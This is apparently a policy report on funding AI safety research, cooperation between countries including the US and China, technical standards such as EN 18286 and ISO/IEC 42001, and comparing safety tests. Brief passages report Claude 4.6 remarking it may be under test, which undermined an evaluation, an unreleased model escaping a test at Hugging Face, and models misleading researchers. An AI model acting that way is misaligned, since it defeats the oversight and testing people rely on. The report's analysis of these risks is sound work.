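More money does not immediately produce more researchers. If only 100 people could lead a certain kind of project, doubling the budget might mostly raise their pay. The Alignment Project could fund only about 7% of its applicants, so there is no shortage of people who want to do this work. Resolution says the shortage is of experienced researchers who can found and lead teams, and admits that its own recruitment may make this worse. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. Public funders could do more for the long-term supply by paying for doctorates and early research posts, but it would take years for the people they fund to become team leaders.

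Many academics also lack access to the most advanced models. A method that works on a small public model may fail on a far more capable one, and some of the most important failures may not appear in small models. Resolution expects developers to keep some of their strongest models private for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. A university department would struggle to meet that standard by itself, but a government laboratory can more easily bear the cost, which is one reason to combine grants with public facilities.

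AI systems now do much of the research themselves. Resolution was founded partly because models had become good enough to run experiments and make progress on difficult mathematics, including disproving the long-standing Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It wants to spend heavily on computing so that a small group can direct many lines of automated research. For a public funder, this makes the shortage of researchers less of an objection but lack of access a more serious one, because outsiders without the best models will fall further behind the companies.

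Automated research also produces mistakes that are hard to catch. A model can check whether a proof is valid more easily than whether the theorem is useful for understanding a real AI system. Resolution plans to test theoretical results against experiments and to have models from different developers check one another's work, but is not confident that this will succeed in time. The models doing the research may share the flaws they are studying, and a model that misleads its users could also mislead safety researchers. Public grants may therefore need to pay for more independent checking, even as the cost of producing results falls.

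## Joint research between countries, including rivals

Countries that fund safety research separately may duplicate one another's work without checking it. They could do some of this research together, but they would have to agree on who pays, who chooses the projects, who owns the results and who may study companies' models.

### Four ways to organise it

In the loosest arrangement, governments agree on topics and each pays its own researchers. The UK and Canada set up such a partnership in May 2024 and planned to exchange staff and look for research they could share. The Alignment Project is more closely coordinated, with several funders supporting a single call for proposals. Coordinated grants are quick to arrange because each government keeps control of its money, but topics that no government wants to pay for still go unfunded.

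Governments could instead pay into a common fund that supports researchers anywhere. Chinese and Western scientists proposed this in Venice in September 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks governments, philanthropists and companies to create several funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. It does not specify the fraction. If that spending were $500 billion a year, 1% would be $5 billion, nearly 140 times the size of the Alignment Project.

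A fund open to every government might spend much of its money on access to AI, because its members may have priorities other than safety. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General said he would soon recommend a Global Fund for AI. His priorities include both safety standards and more capacity for developing countries (UN News, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

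In a network, existing laboratories stay under national control but share methods and work on some projects together. Government testing institutes formed one in November 2024, but China was not among the founders. It can be hard to tell what a network adds. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that members of the Chinese AI Safety Network, a domestic group, might have done the projects it lists even without the network.

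The most ambitious design is a single laboratory that many countries own. The table shows how each design would typically work.

| | Coordinated grants | Common fund | Network | Shared laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Each government pays its own researchers | Members pay into one budget | Each government pays for its own laboratory | Members split the cost |
| Who decides | National funders, on agreed topics | A board advised by expert reviewers | The laboratories, by consensus | A council of members and a director |
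| Who owns the results | The researchers' institutions | Grantees, usually with a duty to publish | Whichever laboratories did the work | The laboratory, with licences for members |
| Access to companies' models | Each team makes its own arrangements | The fund could negotiate for its grantees | Depends on each laboratory's agreements | One agreement with each developer, or the laboratory's own models |

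### A "CERN for AI"

Proposals for a shared laboratory often refer to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, an American professor who wanted a large, well-funded centre for basic research that would share its results with the world.

People have since used the phrase for different kinds of institutions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes between a laboratory that would train frontier models, one that would apply AI to problems such as clean energy, and a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems.

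*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and fairly detailed plan for a safety laboratory, the "AI Safety Project". It would recruit leading researchers and give them engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. Governments that take the risks seriously, such as the US and the UK, would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and more countries would join later. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own other inventions with commercial value, or license them cheaply.

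Companies might refuse access to their models, because a researcher who can study a model closely may be able to copy it. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership and matching access to the task. Researchers can run many safety tests by sending a model questions. Those who study its inner workings need the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough. The project could also draw safety staff away from the companies where accidents begin, though some could work at both. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the project would be the best way to make AI safer.

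A laboratory that trained its own frontier models would not have to ask companies for access. Ho and colleagues treat such a laboratory as a separate institution, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", meant mainly to bring advanced AI to countries that lack it. It could offer its technology to governments that accept safety rules, and could easily take on safety research. But it would struggle to spread powerful general-purpose systems without also spreading dangerous ones. It would also add another competitor to the race unless its members gave up their own programmes.

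CERN is a fair comparison on cost. Like the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, it needs equipment that no university and few countries could buy alone. CERN also shows that countries can share control. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, nine years after the end of a war in which several of them had fought each other. Members pay roughly according to national income, but each has one vote.

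Physics is a poor guide to AI cooperation in other ways. Nobody owns or sells the particles that CERN studies, so its scientists can publish nearly everything. The most important AI models belong to competing companies, and a discovery about them may have commercial or military value. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work, but a similar promise would be hard to keep for AI because the software is general-purpose.

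CERN's physicists also need one enormous machine, while AI researchers can use computers on another continent. CERN approved its largest accelerator in 1994 and switched it on 14 years later. AI chips bought early in a project that long would be obsolete by the end.

### What scientists have agreed to study

Scientists have agreed on research topics more easily than governments would agree on a joint laboratory. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the field into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. For an AI agent that manages hospital records, this would mean measuring how often it deletes files by mistake, designing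 it to do so less often, and stopping it when it does.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a second meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, adds a fourth area, societal resilience. The reason given is that growing numbers of malfunctions and misuse show that prevention is not enough. Several of its priorities concern accidents directly:

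- tests that still work when a model realises it is being tested
- ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems
- secure environments that contain an agent's mistakes
- monitoring that lets people step in while an agent is running
- shared incident reporting.

The first of these is already urgent. When the testing company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output included so many remarks about possibly being in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

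A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The main report states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For those incidents, new joint research would help less than getting companies to use what they already know.

The IDAIS meetings are smaller and focus more on extreme risks. Their Venice statement asks governments to treat safety research as an area of cooperation separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. Its main research priority is finding ways to verify what a developer or another government claims about an AI system. A July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that do not do what people intend.

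By the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the main subject was misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They mentioned loss of control as a future challenge.

The Singapore and IDAIS documents do not bind any government or provide funding. The Singapore priorities are broad, covering seven policy areas from child safety to biological weapons, so a funder could cite them to justify almost any safety project.

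### Which research rivals can share

Both Singapore reports look for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors can share with little harm to their own interests. They draw on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which considers four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research could speed up AI development everywhere, and it could help the weaker country catch up. It could expose other secrets, since researchers studying whether AI could disrupt a power grid may need to know the grid's weak points. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

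Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these dangers:

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: written procedures and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
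| Evaluations: measuring what systems can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the least risky area for joint work because they mostly record what everyone already knows, though governments sometimes use talks about them to favour their own industries. Verification tests a claim that one side has already made, so the partners can limit in advance what they reveal. Evaluations are riskier because testers need techniques that bring out a model's full ability, and the same techniques make it more useful. For instance, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. Sharing computers is riskier still because partners can use them to run almost anything.

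The ratings are expert judgements of the risks. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate the benefits of each kind of research, and they do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations or infrastructure altogether. Protocols may be the safest area partly because writing them produces the least new knowledge.

### Two projects put to the test

American and Chinese researchers might, for example, work together on software that proves a published safety score came from the model a company released, without revealing the model. A government could use it to check that a foreign developer had fixed a dangerous agent. The software would not make any model more capable, and both countries would learn the same things from building it. The project need not expose secrets if the software works without details of either country's chips. The main danger is a hidden flaw that would let one side fake a result.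 The partners could reduce that danger by publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

This project does well on all four counts, and there is demand for tools of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. But methods for verifying large models are immature, and even a genuine score would be misleading if the test was bad.

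If the same researchers shared a large computing centre to study how agents escape from test environments, Chinese participants could use the chips to train more powerful models, including military ones. They might also gain computing power that American export controls are meant to deny them. Either side could tamper with the equipment, and the experiments would produce knowledge useful for breaking into other networks. Joint monitoring would make secret projects easier to detect, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, but each government would have to trust it.

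The partners could make the centre safer by putting it in a third country, approving every experiment and using only older models, but they would then learn less about the systems most likely to cause serious accidents. A "CERN for AI" that included both countries would face the same trade-off, so it would be easier to start one among allies.

### The argument over research with China

Cooperation with China would build on existing research ties. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook the UK as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers had no foreign author.

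The main argument for more joint research is that countries share the risk of accidents. Chinese developers may be more willing to adopt a technique that stops agents from escaping if Chinese scientists helped to test it.

Sharing results also makes duplicated effort more useful. Suppose an American and a Chinese team each have an independent 60% chance of solving a problem. Each country has a 60% chance of getting a solution if the teams keep their results secret, and an 84% chance, at no extra cost, if they share them. Merging the teams would save money but lose the second attempt, which is a reason to keep them separate and share results.

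Contact may be useful in itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue this for the American and Chinese governments in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Scientists who already know each other could also help officials interpret an alert. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials also see talks as a source of information about China's advances and weaknesses. China would presumably learn about American weaknesses the same way.

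Opponents of joint research worry most about technology transfer. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 its researchers published a design called the residual network, which made much deeper neural networks practical and helped AI developers everywhere. The laboratory's first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company. People who give more weight to the American lead in AI are more likely to see this history as a warning than as a success.

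Joint research also raises fears of espionage. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A ban on joint research would not have stopped him, because he was an employee, but a joint project would give spies another way to steal secrets.

Researchers may already be legally required to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and find out whether export controls cover the technology. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks cover the features of a particular technology, so they may not distinguish a harmless safety protocol from a method for drawing out a model's hacking ability. When the US and China renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

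The political climate has also worsened. In November 2026 the US and nine partners in Pax Silica, a US-led technology initiative, agreed to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies. A Chinese state newspaper objected in an article titled *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

Joint research could also lend scientific respectability to Chinese policies that have little to do with accidents. In July 2026 President Xi spoke publicly about loss of control of AI, apparently for the first time. DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that he meant exactly what safety researchers mean, because a day earlier an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. A joint programme on "controllable AI" might therefore support censorship. The danger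 is smaller when the partners study a narrowly defined problem, such as whether an agent stops when its user tells it to.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to shared machines and unreleased models than to published research. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so foreign scientists can study how those models fail without a joint laboratory or anyone's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts such open models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, which is close enough for many kinds of accident research.

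### How earlier rivals worked together

In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some AI safety methods may be similarly safe to share, but a training method that also makes models more capable is not.

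The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a closer parallel to verification research. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Each side could then judge whether the other's instruments were accurate. Two years later, the governments brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. They already wanted an agreement, so the experiment only had to remove a technical obstacle.

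Informal meetings may help rival countries begin joint research. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, with influencing several arms control treaties, and presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) as a similar effort. It is hard to know how many of those treaties governments would have reached anyway.

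China and the US have worked together successfully on health. From 1993 to 1995 their scientists followed almost 250,000 women in China and found that folic acid pills taken around the time of conception greatly reduced serious birth defects. Both countries could use the result at once, and neither lost an advantage by sharing it.

Large shared facilities have a more mixed record. ITER, whose members include China, Russia and the US, is nine years behind schedule. The International Space Station kept operating after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, partly because the Russian and American sections depend on each other. China never joined the station. Congress has restricted NASA's work with China since 2011, and China built its own station.

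Because of the war in Ukraine, CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, affecting hundreds of scientists. An AI laboratory shared with a rival could break up just as suddenly, perhaps during a crisis when its work was most needed. Each partner would need its own copy of the data and enough trained staff to carry on alone.

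## International technical standards

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification of how to make, test or manage something. Standards can help spread safety techniques that joint research produces but few companies might otherwise adopt. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early argument that international standards could reduce AI risk by spreading safe practice between laboratories and countries and by helping rivals trust one another's systems. He also warned that market demand would produce standards for products on sale but do much less for safety during research.

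### How committees write standards

The best-known standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national organisations, such as Germany's DIN, and each country has one vote.

A new standard usually starts with a proposal from a national member. If two-thirds of the voting members on the relevant committee approve, and four or five of them promise experts, a working group writes a draft. Many of the experts work for companies that will use the standard. After rounds of comments, the national members vote on a full draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the members want further technical changes, they vote again before publication. The process usually takes about three years.

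European standards follow a similar route, but the European Commission can request standards to support a law. In 2023 it requested standards for the AI Act from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted EN 18286, which describes how a company should manage the quality of its high-risk AI systems. In Germany, DIN (2026) took public comments on the draft until 20 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, more than three years after the first request.

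### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO and CEN standards are voluntary, but a law can give companies a strong reason to follow them. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard once the European Commission has approved it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements covered by that standard. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. A company can comply in another way, but it has to prove that its method is good enough.

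This presumption began in October 2026, when the Commission listed EN 18286. BSI, the British standards body, had announced in July that the standard already provided it (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*).

Courts can also give standards legal force. A judge deciding whether a developer was negligent may ask whether it followed the industry's published practice. In a 2016 case about faulty stone that had cracked the floors of an Irish youth centre, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

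Buyers and insurers can push developers to follow a standard without a new law. A hospital group can refuse to buy an AI system whose developer isn't certified to the standard, and an insurer can charge that developer more. In the 1890s American fire insurers supported the electrical testing laboratory now known as UL, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Insurers can do the same for AI only if they can tell which practices reduce claims, but they have little accident data.

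World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species even though an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifying word. A government that ignored an international AI standard could face a similar complaint, though the exception leaves room for stricter safety rules.

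### Who has published what

ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, SC 42, began work in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should run an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records it uses to control its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance on managing AI risk. The 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, including mathematical ones that can prove limited claims about how a network responds to small changes in its input.

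The EU hoped to rely on international standards where it could, and CEN can adopt an ISO standard unchanged. But in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider effects on individuals and society, but it lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

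The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard, EN 18286. It covers one of the ten areas in the request, which also include risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, wrote that the set was due by August 2025 but would slip to 2026. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were open for public comment until 11 July 2026, according to CYS, the Cypriot standards body. The European Union postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems in a regulation that cites late standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons.

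In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mostly publishes voluntary guidance and helps private bodies write formal standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 divides the management of AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework gained some legal force in January 2026, when a Texas law began to offer a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's companion guidance on generative AI. NIST has also begun using public input to write early "zero drafts" of standards, which it hands to standards committees to save them time.

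China's government directs standard-setting more closely. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommended, though regulators can rely on them when they review a product. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and a recommended one on the security of generative AI services followed in November. The security standard sets numerical targets, such as refusing at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. These targets are easy to check, but many of the forbidden questions concern politics, so a good score is only weak evidence of low accident risk.

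The table shows how matters stood in early December 2026.

| Standard or framework | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Robustness of neural networks | Published 2021 and 2023 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for the EU AI Act | Published July 2026, with legal effect since October |
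| Other European standards for the Act | Risk, data, oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and more | Late; none known to have gained legal effect |
| Main EU rules on high-risk systems | The duties these standards support | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on risk | Published January 2023 |
| GB 45438 | Labels on AI-generated content in China | Mandatory since September 2025 |
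| GB/T 45654 | Security of generative AI services in China | Recommended, in effect since November 2025 |
| White House minimum standards | AI companies' internal controls | Due 31 January 2027 |

The harmonised European standards cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, not general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models can follow the EU's Code of Practice instead, but doing so gives them no presumption of compliance. The standards would therefore have had little relevance to the break-in at Hugging Face, where an unreleased model escaped from a test.

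### From legal text to an auditor's check

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The developer of the skin-cancer app in Arnold and Toner's scenario could not tell from either phrase how many photographs to test the app on, or which ones.

A standard is supposed to fill that gap. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that other people can reproduce. The European standard on robustness is unfinished, but a clause for this app might require three things:

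- The developer lists the conditions of use, including the range of skin tones, cameras and lighting.
- In every skin-tone group, the app detects at least 85% of melanomas, and the test shows this with 95% confidence.
- If a photograph is too blurred to assess, the app asks for another one and does not give a result.

Suppose the developer tests the app on 50 photographs of melanomas on dark skin and it detects 46, or 92%. This is above the required rate, but with so few photographs, the app's true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%, so the auditor rejects the result. The developer then collects 500 photographs and the app detects 460, again 92%. The plausible minimum is now about 90%, so the app passes.

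The auditor must also check that none of the photographs came from the training data, that they resemble those real users take, and that the developer tested the version it sells. Repeating part of the test would show whether the reported figures are right. An app like this would usually need an outside assessor because it is a medical device. For most of the other uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the provider can carry out the assessment itself.

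The 85% threshold is the hardest part of the clause to justify, because it allows the app to miss 15 of every 100 melanomas. Medical evidence can inform the threshold, but engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to set it. A committee can avoid arguing over the number by letting each company set its own, but an auditor can then confirm only that the company met its own target.

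### Certified processes and safe systems

To be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the same developer would hire a certification company, since ISO does not issue certificates. The company's auditors would read the developer's policies, interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year. The developer could pass honestly and still sell the faulty app if it had assessed the risks carefully but overlooked skin tone.

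Medical devices provide a notorious example of the gap. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The auditors announced their visits, and the manufacturer hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. The EU later required certifiers to make unannounced visits. Auditors could also approve an unsafe system from an honest AI developer, because auditors who check only procedures will miss any flaw that the procedures don't catch.

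Good procedures can prevent accidents. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified to an occupational safety standard and found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. The benefit may be smaller for AI, because factories have long experience of what injures workers, while AI developers are still discovering how their systems fail.

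Testing the product also has limits. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data in fewer than one task in a million, a tester would need to run about three million independent, realistic tasks without a failure. The developer might replace the model before the test was over, whereas a process certificate at least covers how the company handles the next version.

Some standards combine the two approaches. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, requires the developer to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Test results can support one part of the argument and good procedures another, and a reviewer can look for gaps. A similar standard for AI agents could require the developer to explain why an agent could not leave its test environment, and what would happen if it did.

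In Europe, the standard for how an AI provider manages its work, EN 18286, has come first. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything", but the requirements for the behaviour of the AI system itself belong mainly to other standards, which are still late.

### The White House accord

The US has begun setting standards for AI companies outside the international bodies. President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight. The accord also includes protections against unintended access to computer systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times'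 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work without a common benchmark and may at first have to judge each company against its own rules.

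The accord addresses a weakness that Cihon identified in 2019, because internal controls can apply while a model is still in development. A rule on unintended access is relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face. The accord has also moved quickly, with about four months between its signing and the deadline for the standards.

That speed comes partly from excluding other countries, which would have had a vote and a chance to comment at ISO. The accord is between the US government and American companies. People in other countries use these companies' models and could benefit from better controls, but their governments have no say in them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised one of the terms as "police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised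 the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, though Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

A national standard can become an international one. Britain's 1979 standard on quality management was the basis for ISO 9001, which organisations around the world now use. The American minimum standards could also become international if the government publishes them in enough detail and submits them to SC 42. The government may be reluctant to submit them, however, because other countries would then be able to change them.

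### What common standards can achieve

International standards give people in different countries shared definitions of technical terms. If a Japanese hospital and a German developer both use SC 42's definition of robustness, they are less likely to discover after an accident that they had meant different things by the term.

Common standards can also lower costs. Suppose a developer sells a product in ten countries and each requires its own $200,000 safety assessment. If all ten accept one assessment, the developer saves $1.8 million. This saving matters most to small companies, and it leaves more money for fixing problems. A common standard saves much less if each country still checks compliance separately.

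A standard can also put pressure on careless companies. Once most developers keep logs that let investigators reconstruct an accident, a developer without them will find it harder to win customers or defend itself in court. The pressure is weaker when customers cannot see whether a developer follows the standard, or when the victims of an accident are not customers.

Common standards can also lead countries to make the same mistake. If ten countries each ran an independent test with a 50% chance of catching a particular flaw, at least one would almost certainly catch it. If they all relied on a single shared test, the chance would stay at 50%. Countries whose own tests missed the flaw would benefit little unless another country told them about it, so this is an argument for sharing test results as well as keeping some variety in the tests.

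### Objections

Standards committees are slow, taking an average of six years to produce a European standard. On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed reforms to cut this to four years (The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). Even four years is a long time in AI development, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four years before the proposal. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes another change, under which a draft that does well in the public comment stage will normally be published without a further vote. Committees can also write standards that last longer by specifying the result, such as an agent that stops when told to, and leaving the method open.

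Writing standards quickly is risky when the science is immature. In February 2025 about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their scope, their level of technical detail and how they fit together. A committee cannot write a reliable test for a property that researchers don't yet know how to measure, but it can standardise simpler precautions, such as keeping logs, limiting an agent's access and having a tested way to shut it down. The accidents of 2026 suggest that companies do not always take even these precautions.

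Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the EU's AI standards. The Commission replied that the work needed industry's technical knowledge and that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The number of experts is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a company can pay someone to attend every meeting and write the first draft.

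Civil society has some say in the standards. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and an association of small businesses leads the group that drafted it. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). The dispute over industry's influence would be much easier to settle if the standards bodies published their minutes and named their experts' employers.

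Standards bodies also charge for many of their documents, which helps pay for their work. DIN's price for the draft of EN 18286 started at €149.80. A company can easily afford that, but the price may deter a patient who wants to know what an app's maker should have done, especially if the answer is spread across several documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they are part of the law. The Commission holds that this right covers only standards already listed in the Official Journal, so people may have to pay to read a draft while they can still influence it.

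Governments can use standards to protect their own industries. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption standard, which foreign companies could obtain only by working with selected Chinese firms. It shelved the requirement in 2004 after American protests. An AI standard could have the same effect if it required test data or a laboratory that only domestic companies could use. WTO rules offer some protection, but disputes can take years, and governments can invoke national security. Foreign companies may also regard a justified safety rule as a trade barrier. The EU's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 raises costs for companies that are already certified, but the Commission had a substantive reason, since the AI Act is meant to protect the people a system might harm.

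## Comparing safety tests across countries

Two government testing institutes can follow the same standard, test the same AI model and still get different results. If a British institute reports that an agent is safe enough to manage hospital records and a Japanese institute reports that it isn't, the agent may behave worse in Japanese, or the institutes may have measured it differently. Neither government can rely on the other's result until it knows which explanation is correct.

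### Why results differ

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first guide from an international network of testing institutes, covers many of the choices that can change a score. The table lists the main ones.

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Clearer instructions may stop a model from misunderstanding a task or refusing it |
| Tools | An agent that can run programs may solve tasks, or do damage, that it otherwise could not |
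| Attempts | Each extra attempt is another chance to succeed or to make a mistake |
| Settings | More reasoning generally improves performance, and a higher "temperature" makes output more random |
| Scoring | One grader may accept a half-hearted refusal that another counts as a failure |
| Language | Safeguards that work in English may fail in Japanese |
| Model version | The developer may update the model between tests, or the company hosting it may run a compressed copy |

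Testers sometimes vary these choices on purpose. NAAIMES recommends always scoring answers the same way, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to measure the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may keep another from performing at its best. It also advises testers to keep full logs and record every setting, the exact model version and the company that hosted the model, so that others can check the work.

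Even with identical settings, sample size can decide whether an agent passes. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in 4% of tasks, and two institutes agree that a rate above 5% is a fail. An institute that runs 25 tasks will fail the agent if it sees two or more deletions, which will happen by chance 26% of the time. If both institutes run 25 tasks, they will disagree 39% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of wrongly failing the agent drops to about 5%.

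The number of attempts can matter more. Suppose one institute runs each task five times and counts the task as failed if the agent deletes a file in any attempt. If the attempts are independent, the agent fails about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.96⁵), far above the limit however many tasks the institute uses. Both results are correct. The first estimates the risk per use, and the second estimates the risk of losing at least one file in five uses. If the institutes publish the outcome of every attempt, each can recalculate the other's result by its own rule.

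### The network of testing institutes

Testing institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to the network's *Mission Statement* (2024). It had the same ten members in July 2026.

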